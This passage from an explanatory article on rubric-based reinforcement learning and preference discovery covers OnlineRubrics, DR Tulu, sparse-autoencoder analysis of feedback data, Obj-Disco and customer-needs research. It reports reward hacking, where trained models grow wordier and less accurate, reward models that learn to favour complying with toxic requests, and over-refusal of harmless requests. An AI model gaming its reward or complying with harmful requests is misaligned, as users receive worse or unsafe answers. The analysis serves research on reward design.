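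A better grader would solve much of this problem, because it wouldn't count an answer as relevant just for claiming to be, but it couldn't make up for missing criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader, then had three other language models compare its answers with the untrained model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

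About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this imbalance caused the decline but haven't tested rubrics with a different balance. They suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step.

### Asking a model what the rubric leaves out

Rezaei and colleagues call their method OnlineRubrics. For each prompt, it works as follows:

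1. Sample eight answers from the model in training and eight from a *control model*, which is either the model as it was before training or the model from the previous step.
2. Show another language model one answer of each kind, along with the rubric, and ask which differences the rubric doesn't cover.
3. Have it turn those differences into new criteria, each with a positive weight that reflects its importance relative to the existing ones.
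4. After all eight comparisons, merge the duplicates. About eight new criteria usually remain.
5. Score the answers on the old and new criteria together, and update the model.

In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers both say this and explain that calcium carbonate forms, so both get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The other adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which Rezaei and colleagues consider accurate but unnecessary. Comparing the answers could produce one criterion that rewards mentioning specificity and another that rewards leaving out unneeded detail.

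The new criteria don't build up over time. In the published algorithm, the list of additions starts empty whenever a prompt comes up again, so a criterion that helped in one round lasts only if the language model generates it again.

### What the bound promises

Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a mathematical bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The *gradient* is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. They prove that

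error in the gradient ≤ S × W

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring minus signs, and S measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. (Formally, S is the square root of the average squared length of the gradient of log π, where π is the probability that the model gives an answer.) The reasoning is that the true reward and the rubric reward differ only by the missing criteria that an answer matches, so they can never differ by more than W.

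If the missing criteria have weights of 4 and −2, W is 6, and adding the one worth 4 reduces W to 2. This lowers the limit on the error, but the error can still grow. Suppose a rubric lacks a criterion worth 3 for useful background and another worth −3 for excessive length, and every answer with background is also too long. The two omissions cancel, so the error is zero. Adding only the background criterion halves the limit, but training then favors long answers that are no better overall.

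The bound also assumes that people actually care about each added criterion and give it the weight that the language model chose. The formula has no term for invented criteria, but adding one with a weight of 4 can increase the possible error by as much as leaving out a real one. The bound doesn't cover mistakes by the grader or guarantee a better model at the end of training. Rezaei and colleagues describe the method as a step toward the full set of criteria and don't expect it to recover them all.

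### Did the extra criteria help?

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on two datasets with human-written rubrics. The generalist set had 1,500 everyday training prompts with about 10 criteria each. The expert set had 1,864 prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 criteria each.

The table shows the main results in percent. The "rubric score" columns use human-written criteria for prompts that the model hadn't trained on. In AlpacaEval, a language model chooses between the trained model's answers and those of a fixed baseline. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The first three results come from generalist training and the last two from expert training.

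| Source of the reward | Generalist rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Expert rubric score | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Overall rating by a language model | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubric | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
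| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics beat human-written rubrics alone by more than 8 points on AlpacaEval, but only by 2 or 3 points after adjusting for length. It also gained about 2 points when answers were scored against human-written criteria. Criteria drawn from single answers did almost as well on that measure, so the advantage of comparing answers shows up mainly when a language model picks the winner.

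The choice of control model made little difference. This is slightly surprising, because a model is nearly identical to its predecessor from one step earlier, so their answers differ mostly by chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing any two answers to the same prompt, rather than from spotting what training has changed. For a flaw like self-praise, the model from before training still seems the safer control. Once a model praises itself in every answer, its predecessor from one step earlier probably does too, so comparing the two would not reveal the flaw.

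An outside test of OnlineRubrics was much less favorable. Ding and colleagues compared it with their own method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 5.9 when trained with OnlineRubrics, 15.8 when trained with the physicians' rubrics alone, and 12.6 with no training. A model with 8 billion parameters scored about the same with OnlineRubrics (20.2) as with the physicians' rubrics (20.5). Ding and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran each experiment only once, but their results suggest that extra criteria can do harm.

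### New qualities or old ones again?

Rezaei and colleagues had a language model group the new criteria by theme. The most common themes were reproducibility and transparency, practicality, and resistance to gaming. Others included clear organization, causal reasoning, and handling uncertainty.

One published example of OnlineRubrics uses a request for an economical way to make a particular compound from glyoxal. The human-written rubric had 20 criteria, and OnlineRubrics added 13. At least four of these largely repeat the originals: start from glyoxal, identify hazards at each step, offer an alternative route and name the chemicals correctly. Repeating a criterion only increases its weight. Other additions, such as explaining how to purify the product, seem to be new.

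Another new criterion is that the answer should stay in one language. It may well address a real flaw that appeared in training, but the researchers had anticipated it, since their instructions to the language model mention language switching as something to look out for.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of an unanticipated feature. The researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey of research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which language models consult outside documents. The starting rubric had one criterion, which was to mention the first paper on the subject. Some answers contained Python code. A language model comparing the answers added a penalty for irrelevant code, and code then became less common.

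### What triggers a new criterion?

The full DR Tulu system trains a model to search the web and write long reports with citations. At every step, a language model compares several of the trained model's current answers, along with the searches behind them. It writes positive criteria for strengths and useful new facts, and negative ones for faults such as copying sources word for word. The system then discards any new criterion on which all answers score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. Without these changing criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower. Some of the benefit probably comes from the new facts, since a criterion such as "mentions benchmark A" adds knowledge but no new kind of quality.

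Discarding criteria that give every answer the same score saves computation, but it misses flaws that all the answers share, as does using the previous step's model as a control. If every answer contains irrelevant code, a penalty for irrelevant code doesn't distinguish between them, so the system drops the penalty.

Other methods change a rubric only under particular conditions. *RARE* (2026) replaces a criterion once it is saturated and keeps the number of criteria fixed. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model diagnose problems in a batch of answers and consult records of earlier evaluations, and instructs it to change little or nothing while training is going well. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the rubric when a new turn in the conversation begins, regardless of what the model has been doing.

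*EvoLM* (2026) and EvoRubrics go further and train the rubric writer alongside the model.

| Method | When criteria change | Evidence behind a new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | At every step | Differences between the model's answers and a control model's |
| DR Tulu | At every step | Differences among current answers and their searches |
| *RARE* | When a criterion is saturated | Remaining differences in quality among current answers |
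| *AMARIS* | After a diagnosis of the latest batch | The diagnosis and records of past evaluations |
| *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* | At each turn of a conversation | The conversation so far |
| *EvoLM* | As the rubric writer and the model train in turn | Whether the criteria correctly rank pairs of the model's answers |
| EvoRubrics | At every step | Spread of scores, variety, similarity to human-written rubrics and usefulness for revising answers |

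Developers can also reduce gaming without adding criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides part of the rubric at each step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit but can't add a quality it leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins, so it can't respond to habits the model develops later.

### Whose criteria are they?

In most of these methods, a language model decides which differences matter, which answer is better and how much weight each difference gets. The new criteria may therefore reflect its judgment more than people's. Suppose a trained chatbot opens its comments on an essay with a compliment and the control model doesn't. The language model could write "encourages the writer", which favors the trained chatbot's answer, or "avoids unearned praise", which favors the control model's. Both criteria would describe a real difference between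 the answers.

In the carbon dioxide example, Rezaei and colleagues present the remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable quality missing from the rubric. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a mistake.

The model trained with OnlineRubrics gained about 2 points on human-written rubrics for new prompts, which would be unlikely if the added criteria were only a language model's quirks. The model that writes the criteria also doesn't have to be a stronger one with preferences it could pass on. When Shao and colleagues used the small model they were training as both rubric writer and grader, reinforcement learning still produced a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did those jobs. These results suggest that the additions are useful on the whole, but they can't show whether people care about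 a particular new quality, because a quality missing from the human-written rubrics earns no credit on the test.

Human-written rubrics may also keep the added criteria from drifting. Ding and colleagues tested a version of EvoRubrics that had no access to them. On HealthBench, which was used for training, the 4-billion-parameter model still scored 18.9, compared with 20.8 for the full method. On a different set of medical questions, it scored 11.3, compared with 16.4 for the full method and 15.1 for the untrained model. They think the rubric writer had drifted toward the safety concerns prominent in the medical training data. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists such drift among the risks of changing a rubric and a model together.

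The most direct test would be to ask people whether the new criteria matter. Rezaei and colleagues collected human grades on about 1,000 prompts, but only for the original criteria, and they report no human judgments of the added ones. The closest evidence is mixed and concerns rubrics that models write before any training.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders first wrote their own rubrics and then rated automatic ones as acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. That is a low bar, because people readily recognize objectives on a list that they would never have written down, and an acceptable rubric can still be incomplete. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with pairs of answers in which the worse one often looked better. Language-model judges identified the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with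 human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. However, the models had to write those rubrics from the instructions alone, while OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu let them compare answers first. Seeing answers helped people think of criteria in Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift, and it may help models too.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified rubrics without any human labels. This increased agreement among language-model judges, but not between the judges and people. *Learning to Judge* (2026) reports that each model applies its own criteria consistently, but that the criteria differ between models, as one would expect if taste played a part.

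People and language-model graders disagree most about the kinds of quality that OnlineRubrics often adds. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades by hand, they agreed with about 91% by weight and disagreed mostly on soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language-model judges agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether a research plan met its requirements, but only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear.

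The new criteria are in plain language, so a person could read them and reject the bad ones before they affect training. But with 1,500 prompts, three passes through the data and about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, OnlineRubrics would produce around 36,000 of them. A reviewer could more realistically read a sample from each theme and approve or reject the whole theme. This would probably catch a general preference for longer answers, but it could easily miss a single false claim about limewater.

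## Can unstated preferences be recovered from feedback already collected?

Criteria that a language model writes during training may have little to do with what people want. Preference data is a more direct record of what they want, and many developers already have a lot of it. A single choice doesn't show why the rater made it, but a pattern across thousands of choices can reveal a quality that raters never mentioned and designers didn't anticipate.

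### Turning pairs of answers into features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find such patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for. They first released it in October 2025. It has four steps:

1. Convert both answers in a pair into *embeddings*, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. The result captures how the answers differ, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader.
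2. Train a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a much simpler description. Here it has 32 features to work with and sets all but about four of them to zero for a typical pair. This limit pushes it toward features that each stand for one recognizable kind of difference. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the quality, and a negative value means that the second does.
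3. Show a language model five pairs with high values on a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. Another model then applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the model's verdicts correlate with its values. About 20 of the 32 features pass, on average.
4. Use each remaining feature to predict which answer people chose, while holding the difference in length constant.

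Suppose one reply to a student's essay opens with praise, and the other goes straight to the evidence in a bulleted list. The 1,536 differences might reduce to +2 for "praises the user's work", −1.5 for "uses lists" and zero for nearly everything else. The last step then fits

P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers that the fit supplies. If β for praise is positive, people tend to choose the answer with more praise, even when the two are equally long. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often people choose an answer that has more of the feature than its rival, compared with one that has less.

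The sparse autoencoder is useful mainly because it makes the features readable. When the researchers replaced it with principal component analysis, an older way to summarize data, only about 5 of the 32 features had reliable descriptions.

### What a dataset can measure and what its raters express

The first three steps identify a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the qualities that differ between paired answers, without using people's choices. The fourth step identifies the *expressed preferences*, the measurable ones that predict those choices.

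Movva and colleagues list 22 features with reliable descriptions for LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Only 7 of these features were significantly related to users' votes. In some pairs, for example, one answer offered several options and the other a single polished one, but this difference had no effect on the average win rate.

The researchers analyzed seven datasets. For each of four of these, the table shows one feature that raised the win rate and one that lowered it, with the changes in percentage points.

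| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of abstract advice (+17) | Emphasizing sustainability (−34) |

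The same quality can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favored answers that took a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment favored optimistic answers that left out criticism (+12). A developer who mixes these datasets could therefore end up rewarding flattery inconsistently without anyone having decided how to treat it.

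### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features scored 0.700 on LMArena and the reward model scored 0.716, so the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The average across datasets was 67%, but it was only 30% on HH-RLHF, where the features captured less than half of what the reward model had learned.

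Some of that gap may arise because the method compares only the answers, while whether an answer is suitable can depend on what the user asked. When the researchers added information about the prompt, the score from embeddings on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method might therefore miss a preference for accuracy, even if that was what raters cared about most.

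Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, so the features can be checked against those explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. People's explanations are an imperfect standard, as Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers showed, but the agreement is encouraging because the method did not use these explanations.

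A short description can still be misleading. The 34-point drop for sustainability apparently reflects the raters' dislike of irrelevant advice rather than hostility to environmentalism. When the researchers read the pairs, they found sustainability advice in answers to people who wanted an elegant outfit or help building a website, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

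The fourth step also estimates each feature's effect separately, controlling only for length, so the estimate for one feature can include the effect of another. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them. As a partial check, they put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint models, and 47 of the 50 remained significant.

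### The votes against refusals

The largest effect on LMArena was the 31-point drop for refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one chatbot had usually refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers reversed the choices in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. There was no clear change in other areas, such as mathematics.

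The original score was far below chance, which suggests that the reward model had already learned to favor unsafe answers. The reward therefore took refusal into account, but the developers did not know this. Discovering this showed them which thousand examples to change, though they still had to decide that the votes were wrong.

The same approach can help when people have different tastes. In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of lists. Its weight averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters, so about 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A feature's average weight could likewise be near zero because two groups want opposite things.

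Movva and colleagues gave individual raters their own weight for this one feature, using up to 16 of each rater's conversations. This improved predictions for that rater's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but developers can choose which features to personalize. For example, they could adapt the format to each user but not the politics, to avoid reinforcing people's existing views.

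### Working backward from a reward

Developers sometimes have a reward model but no access to the choices behind it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a system for this situation. It looks for a few plain-language objectives whose weighted sum comes close to the reward model's scores. To find them, it uses *checkpoints*, copies of a language model saved at intervals while it trains against the reward.

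Obj-Disco is a *greedy* algorithm, meaning that it adds whichever objective helps most at the moment and doesn't go back to reconsider earlier ones. Each round works as follows:

1. Take 100 random prompts and find the 25 where the objectives chosen so far predict the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and ask what the training seems to encourage that isn't on the list yet.
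3. Have a language model score answers on each proposed objective, refit the weights, and select the objective that reduces the prediction error most.
4. Keep it only if other language models give similar scores from its description alone, and if the average score follows a predictable trend across checkpoints.

Suppose the list of features contains only "more detail" and predicts a reward of 0.5 for an answer that earns 0.8, which leaves 0.3 unexplained. If the answers with the largest unexplained rewards all help users with something illegal, the language model has a good chance of identifying that pattern. Random prompts would include more answers whose rewards "more detail" already explains.

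Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco consistently captures over 90% of reward behavior. They measured this by training a new model on the discovered objectives and comparing its score on the original reward with that of a model trained in the usual way. The figure is therefore a ratio of two scores, not the share of variation in scores that the objectives explain. It also includes reward the model could already earn before training. If the model scored 8 before training and 10 after normal training, objectives that changed nothing would still get 80%.

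Three studies with people give a more modest picture:

- Sixteen participants made 480 judgments about which of four answers most resembled one from the normally trained model. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time. A model trained on objectives that a language model had proposed in one attempt got 27.1%, and the untrained model got 20.6%.
- Twenty participants tried to identify an objective from examples of how answers had changed. With Obj-Disco's examples they chose correctly from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for random examples.
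- Fifteen participants scored answers on the discovered objectives. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the language model's.

So the objectives do reflect something about the original training, but people often fail to recognize them, even with examples.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues used a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One run of Obj-Disco produced three objectives: clearer and more specific practical advice, longer responses, and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. In 58.8% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco found at least one objective that a language model classed as misaligned. The one-attempt method never found one. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives succeeded in 44.1% of runs, but the difference from Obj-Disco could be due to chance.

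A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore have had about a 41% chance of missing the problem. If runs are independent, three runs would reduce that chance to about 7%. But repeated runs cost more and can produce different lists that someone has to reconcile. Developers also need the checkpoints, which they may not have for somebody else's model.

### Lists of principles

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI (2024), reverses Anthropic's approach of writing principles first. A language model reads people's choices and proposes principles that would explain them. The method then groups similar principles, selects the most useful ones and tests whether a language model can use the resulting list to reproduce the choices.

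Movva and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, using the ten leading features from each on five datasets. Forty-three of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from the older method. Inverse Constitutional AI produced broader principles, such as answering creatively and clearly, and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But each method found some features that the other didn't, so developers could reasonably use both.

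In *SEAL* (2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues measured how strongly reward models responded to a set of wanted and unwanted features. This can show that a reward model rewards a feature it shouldn't, but only if that feature is in the set.

A list of principles may also explain less than it seems to. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied principles from Inverse Constitutional AI in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the second, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided the answer. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. The first matched people's choices in 64.5% of cases and the second in 60.7%.

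The language model may have done better because it supplied criteria that the list lacked. This makes missing features harder to find, since a capable judge can make an incomplete list look complete. When Clifford and colleagues refined the principles, the majority vote improved to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. Different models still interpreted the principles differently. When two models both labeled a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favored about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of the same model.

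Such lists may also help a judge. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports that principles derived from preference data raised a language-model judge's average accuracy on five datasets from 77.3% to 80.6%. Accuracy on the secure-code dataset rose 21.7 points. If all five datasets count equally, accuracy on the other four must have fallen by an average of about 1 point. The principles seem to have been most useful where the judge wasn't already applying the right criteria.

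*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the preferences a system infers from their choices. A language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in movies. After each choice, participants see what the system has inferred about them and can reject or change it. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies, the dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's edits could improve them further. But participants could only edit inferences about existing dimensions, not add new dimensions.

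Language models do much of the naming and scoring in this work, and their preferences differ from people's. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to 27,734 pairs of answers that both people and language models had judged. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about six percentage points less favorable than people to answers that fulfilled harmful requests. All three models tested favored concrete, measurable processes, while people leaned toward flexibility and uncertainty.

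The same study suggests that some influences on a choice are hard to put into words. The sparse autoencoder gave 18 features with reliable descriptions and predicted GPT-5.1's choices with a score of 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5. Features from a network trained directly on those choices scored 0.81, but at most 6 of the 32 had reliable descriptions.

### When the answers never differed

These methods can find a preference that designers didn't know about, such as LMArena users' preference against refusals, but only if the answers people compared differed in the relevant quality. If the answers were always equally flattering, people's choices would fit any weight on flattery. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between those answers would also have no differences in flattery from which to learn a feature. Obj-Disco has the same limit because it needs answers that vary in the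 quality and rewards that vary with it.

The list of measurable preferences can still help, because developers can produce it before paying for ratings. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values, but the answers they rated came from different sources. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment used the sets of four deliberately diverse answers from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. A developer who wanted to know what people think about social justice could have seen from the two lists that PRISM was less suitable.

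The list shows only what varied, so someone has to compare it with a separate list of what people might want, which could come from interviews, complaints or written critiques. If users have complained about flattery and no feature in the data resembles it, the existing ratings may not be enough to determine how much it matters. The developers would then need to write pairs that differ in flattery and collect new choices between them.

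However, a quality's absence from a short list is weak evidence that it is absent from the data. In Community Alignment, the sparse autoencoder found 24 distinct features with reliable descriptions when it had 32 features in total, and 72 when it had 128. Most of those 72 were therefore in the data but missing from the shorter list.

For a quality somebody has already named, a more direct check is to have a language model mark which answer in each pair shows more of it. Movva and colleagues did this with 10,000 pairs per dataset to compare preferences across datasets. If many pairs differ in flattery, the developers can estimate its effect from the choices they already have.

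## How can one tell whether a discovered feature belongs, and how many are still missing?

Movva and colleagues' method can extract dozens of candidate features from old ratings, and more can come from interviews, complaints and language models. Designers have to decide which of these belong in the reward. They also have to decide when to stop looking, which requires some idea of how many features are still missing.

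### Four tests for a candidate

A candidate feature has a good claim to belong in the reward if it predicts judgments that the existing features miss, if it isn't a stand-in for one of them, if people endorse what it would change, and if it still works after a model has trained on it. LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, shows how a feature can pass some of these tests and fail others.

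Designers test whether a candidate feature improves prediction by holding back some ratings, fitting the reward to the rest with and without the feature, and comparing how well each version predicts the held-back ratings. When two answers differ only in that one refuses the request, the reward without a refusal feature predicts an even split, but a 31-point effect implies that people choose the refusal only about 35% of the time. Adding the feature should therefore improve prediction, and one answer refuses while the other doesn't in 16% of LMArena pairs, which is often enough to matter.

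The candidate feature might still be a proxy for something else. Refusals are usually short and unhelpful, and perhaps that is all users dislike about them. Movva and colleagues held length constant, so length can't explain the effect. To test whether unhelpfulness does, designers could compare refusals with answers that comply but are equally unhelpful. If people dislike both equally, a helpfulness feature already covers the complaint. The distinction matters because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn to favor or avoid a feature even if that feature never caused anyone's choice.

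Endorsement is harder to test because a short label doesn't show the consequences of rewarding a feature. "Refuses less often" could describe a chatbot that answers a question about weedkiller or one that writes a threatening letter. Designers would need to show people pairs of answers that the new feature would rank differently. Movva and colleagues asked three outside researchers about 47 features that predicted choices. The researchers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful, but a feature can help someone understand a dataset without being worth rewarding. Users who voted for compliance with toxic requests may not want a chatbot that helps everyone with them. LMArena votes also leave out people affected by the answers, such as the recipient of the threatening letter.

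The last test is to train a model on the new reward and have people judge its answers. A penalty for refusing gives the highest reward to a model that never refuses, whereas most of the rated chatbots sometimes did. The reward model trained on LMArena's votes scored poorly on safety, which is a bad sign, though a chatbot trained on that reward might not behave as the score suggests. Designers should also check other qualities of the answers, since the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues studied made answers less accurate as well as shorter.

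The data therefore do show a dislike of refusals, but designers shouldn't add it to the reward as it stands. They might do better to ask what need explains it. Timoshenko and Hauser (2019), in *Identifying Customer Needs from User-Generated Content*, distinguish a customer's need from the product attributes that can satisfy it. A customer may need to know how much mouthwash to use, and marks on the cap are only one way to show it. Likewise, refusing is an attribute of an answer, while the need is probably to get help with a legitimate question. Designers could replace the candidate feature with two, one that penalizes refusing harmless requests and another that penalizes helping with harmful ones, and run the same tests on each. Someone would still have to decide which requests are harmful.

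### Ranking needs and deciding who accepts them

Product developers have long used Quality Function Deployment to connect customer needs with design decisions. Mitsubishi developed the method at its Kobe shipyards in 1972, and *The Voice of the Customer* (Griffin and Hauser, 1991; journal version 1993) describes how it works. A product team draws up a table called the House of Quality. Each row is a need in the customer's own words, such as "easy to read text" on a computer monitor, and each column is something engineers can measure, such as the brightness of the characters. Customers rate how important each need is and how well existing products meet it. The team then marks which measurements affect which needs.

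This table offers some protection against unneeded requirements. If a column has no marks, its measurement serves no need on the list, and somebody should explain why it is there. Brüel & Kjær's developers similarly asked marketing staff for a scenario in which a proposed feature would be useful. If a row has no marks, nothing in the design addresses that need. Some teams also set priorities by multiplying each need's importance by the gap between their product and the best competitor, so a need with an importance of 8 and a gap of 1 ranks below one with an importance of 5 and a gap of 3.

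Importance ratings have the same weakness as short labels, because customers may not picture what they are rating. Griffin and Hauser therefore had experts create product concepts that each stressed one main need, and compared customers' interest in the concepts with their ratings. Chatbot developers could similarly let people use several versions, each trained to do especially well on one candidate feature.

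Customers don't have the final say on which needs a product should stress. In one of Griffin and Hauser's cases, a $1 billion car program depended on that choice. The development team had to defend its recommendation to the managers responsible for the profits and certify that it had talked to enough customers. OnlineRubrics, by contrast, has no step in which anyone approves a new criterion.

### How many interviews find how many needs?

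Griffin and Hauser partly answered the managers' question about "enough customers." They interviewed 30 potential buyers of coolers, picnic baskets and similar products. Seven analysts, some of them teams, read the transcripts, and the researchers merged the needs the analysts found into a list of 220. Of these, 38 each came up in only one interview, another 43 in exactly two, and the most common need in 24.

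To estimate how many needs nobody had mentioned, the researchers assumed that each need has its own probability, *p*, of coming up in an interview. The chance that *n* interviews all miss it is (1 − p)^n. They also assumed that *p* varies across needs according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging over all needs gives

share missed after n interviews = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

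The best fit was α = 1.45 and β = 7.64. One interview therefore misses 7.64/9.09, or 84%, of the needs. The next interview misses 8.64/10.09, or 86%, of the remaining needs, because these tend to be ones that people seldom mention.

| Interviews | Share of needs found, according to the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 96% |

By this estimate there were about 245 needs in all, and the 30 interviews missed about 25. Griffin and Hauser's rule of thumb that 20 to 30 interviews find 90–95% of needs is slightly more optimistic. Interviews found needs faster in a later study of office equipment, where a single one-hour interview found 33% of 230 needs on average and two found 51%. One two-hour focus group found about the same share (50%), so there was no sign that group discussion brought out extra needs. Interviewers had improved their technique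 by then, but office equipment may also be an easier subject.

The choice of reader also mattered. Analysts found 54% of the needs on average, ranging from 45% to 68%. A professional expert in this kind of research was near the bottom of that range, and the engineering teams that would use the results were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have fixed ideas about what counts as a need. This is a hypothesis, since the comparison included only one expert, but it is a reason to have several people read users' comments about a chatbot.

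The 90% figure excludes needs that no customer would ever raise in an interview, because their *p* is zero. The figure also depends on the shape of the beta curve near zero, where there is little data to check it.

### Needs in online reviews

Timoshenko and Hauser tested whether existing reviews could replace interviews. A market research firm had identified 86 needs for toothbrushes, mouthwash and other oral-care products through interviews. Three analysts from the same firm, who had not worked on that project, then read 8,000 sentences from Amazon reviews. They found 74 of the 86 needs and 8 new ones, such as a quiet product. They searched another 4,000 sentences for the 12 missing needs and found 9. One of the 3 they did not find was a tool that left-handed people can use easily.

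The reviews did well at a lower cost, but they were very repetitive. About half of the sentences expressed a need, and the most common 10% of needs accounted for 54% of those sentences. To save the analysts' time, the researchers trained a neural network to discard sentences without a need. On new sentences, the network kept at least one example of every common need, of 91% of rare needs, and of 84% of needs absent from its training sentences. The filter was therefore least reliable for the kind of need a designer most wants to discover, although a larger set of reviews would give it more chances to keep an example of each need.

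The number of times customers mentioned a need was also a poor guide to its importance. When 197 customers rated the needs from 0 to 100, the correlation between importance and number of mentions was only 0.21. A team that kept only the needs with more mentions than the median would have discarded 29% of the highly important ones.

Customers gave the 8 new needs an average importance of 50, compared with 66 for the 74 that both sources had turned up at first. The lower ratings may not justify leaving the new needs out. Timoshenko and Hauser warn that people often give a need a low rating when they don't expect any product to meet it. Their example is Attack, a concentrated laundry detergent from the Japanese company Kao. Rival firms sold detergent in large boxes and competed on cleaning power and smell, while many customers carried their shopping home on foot or by bicycle to small apartments.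 Attack soon had almost half of the Japanese market.

### Estimating what nobody found

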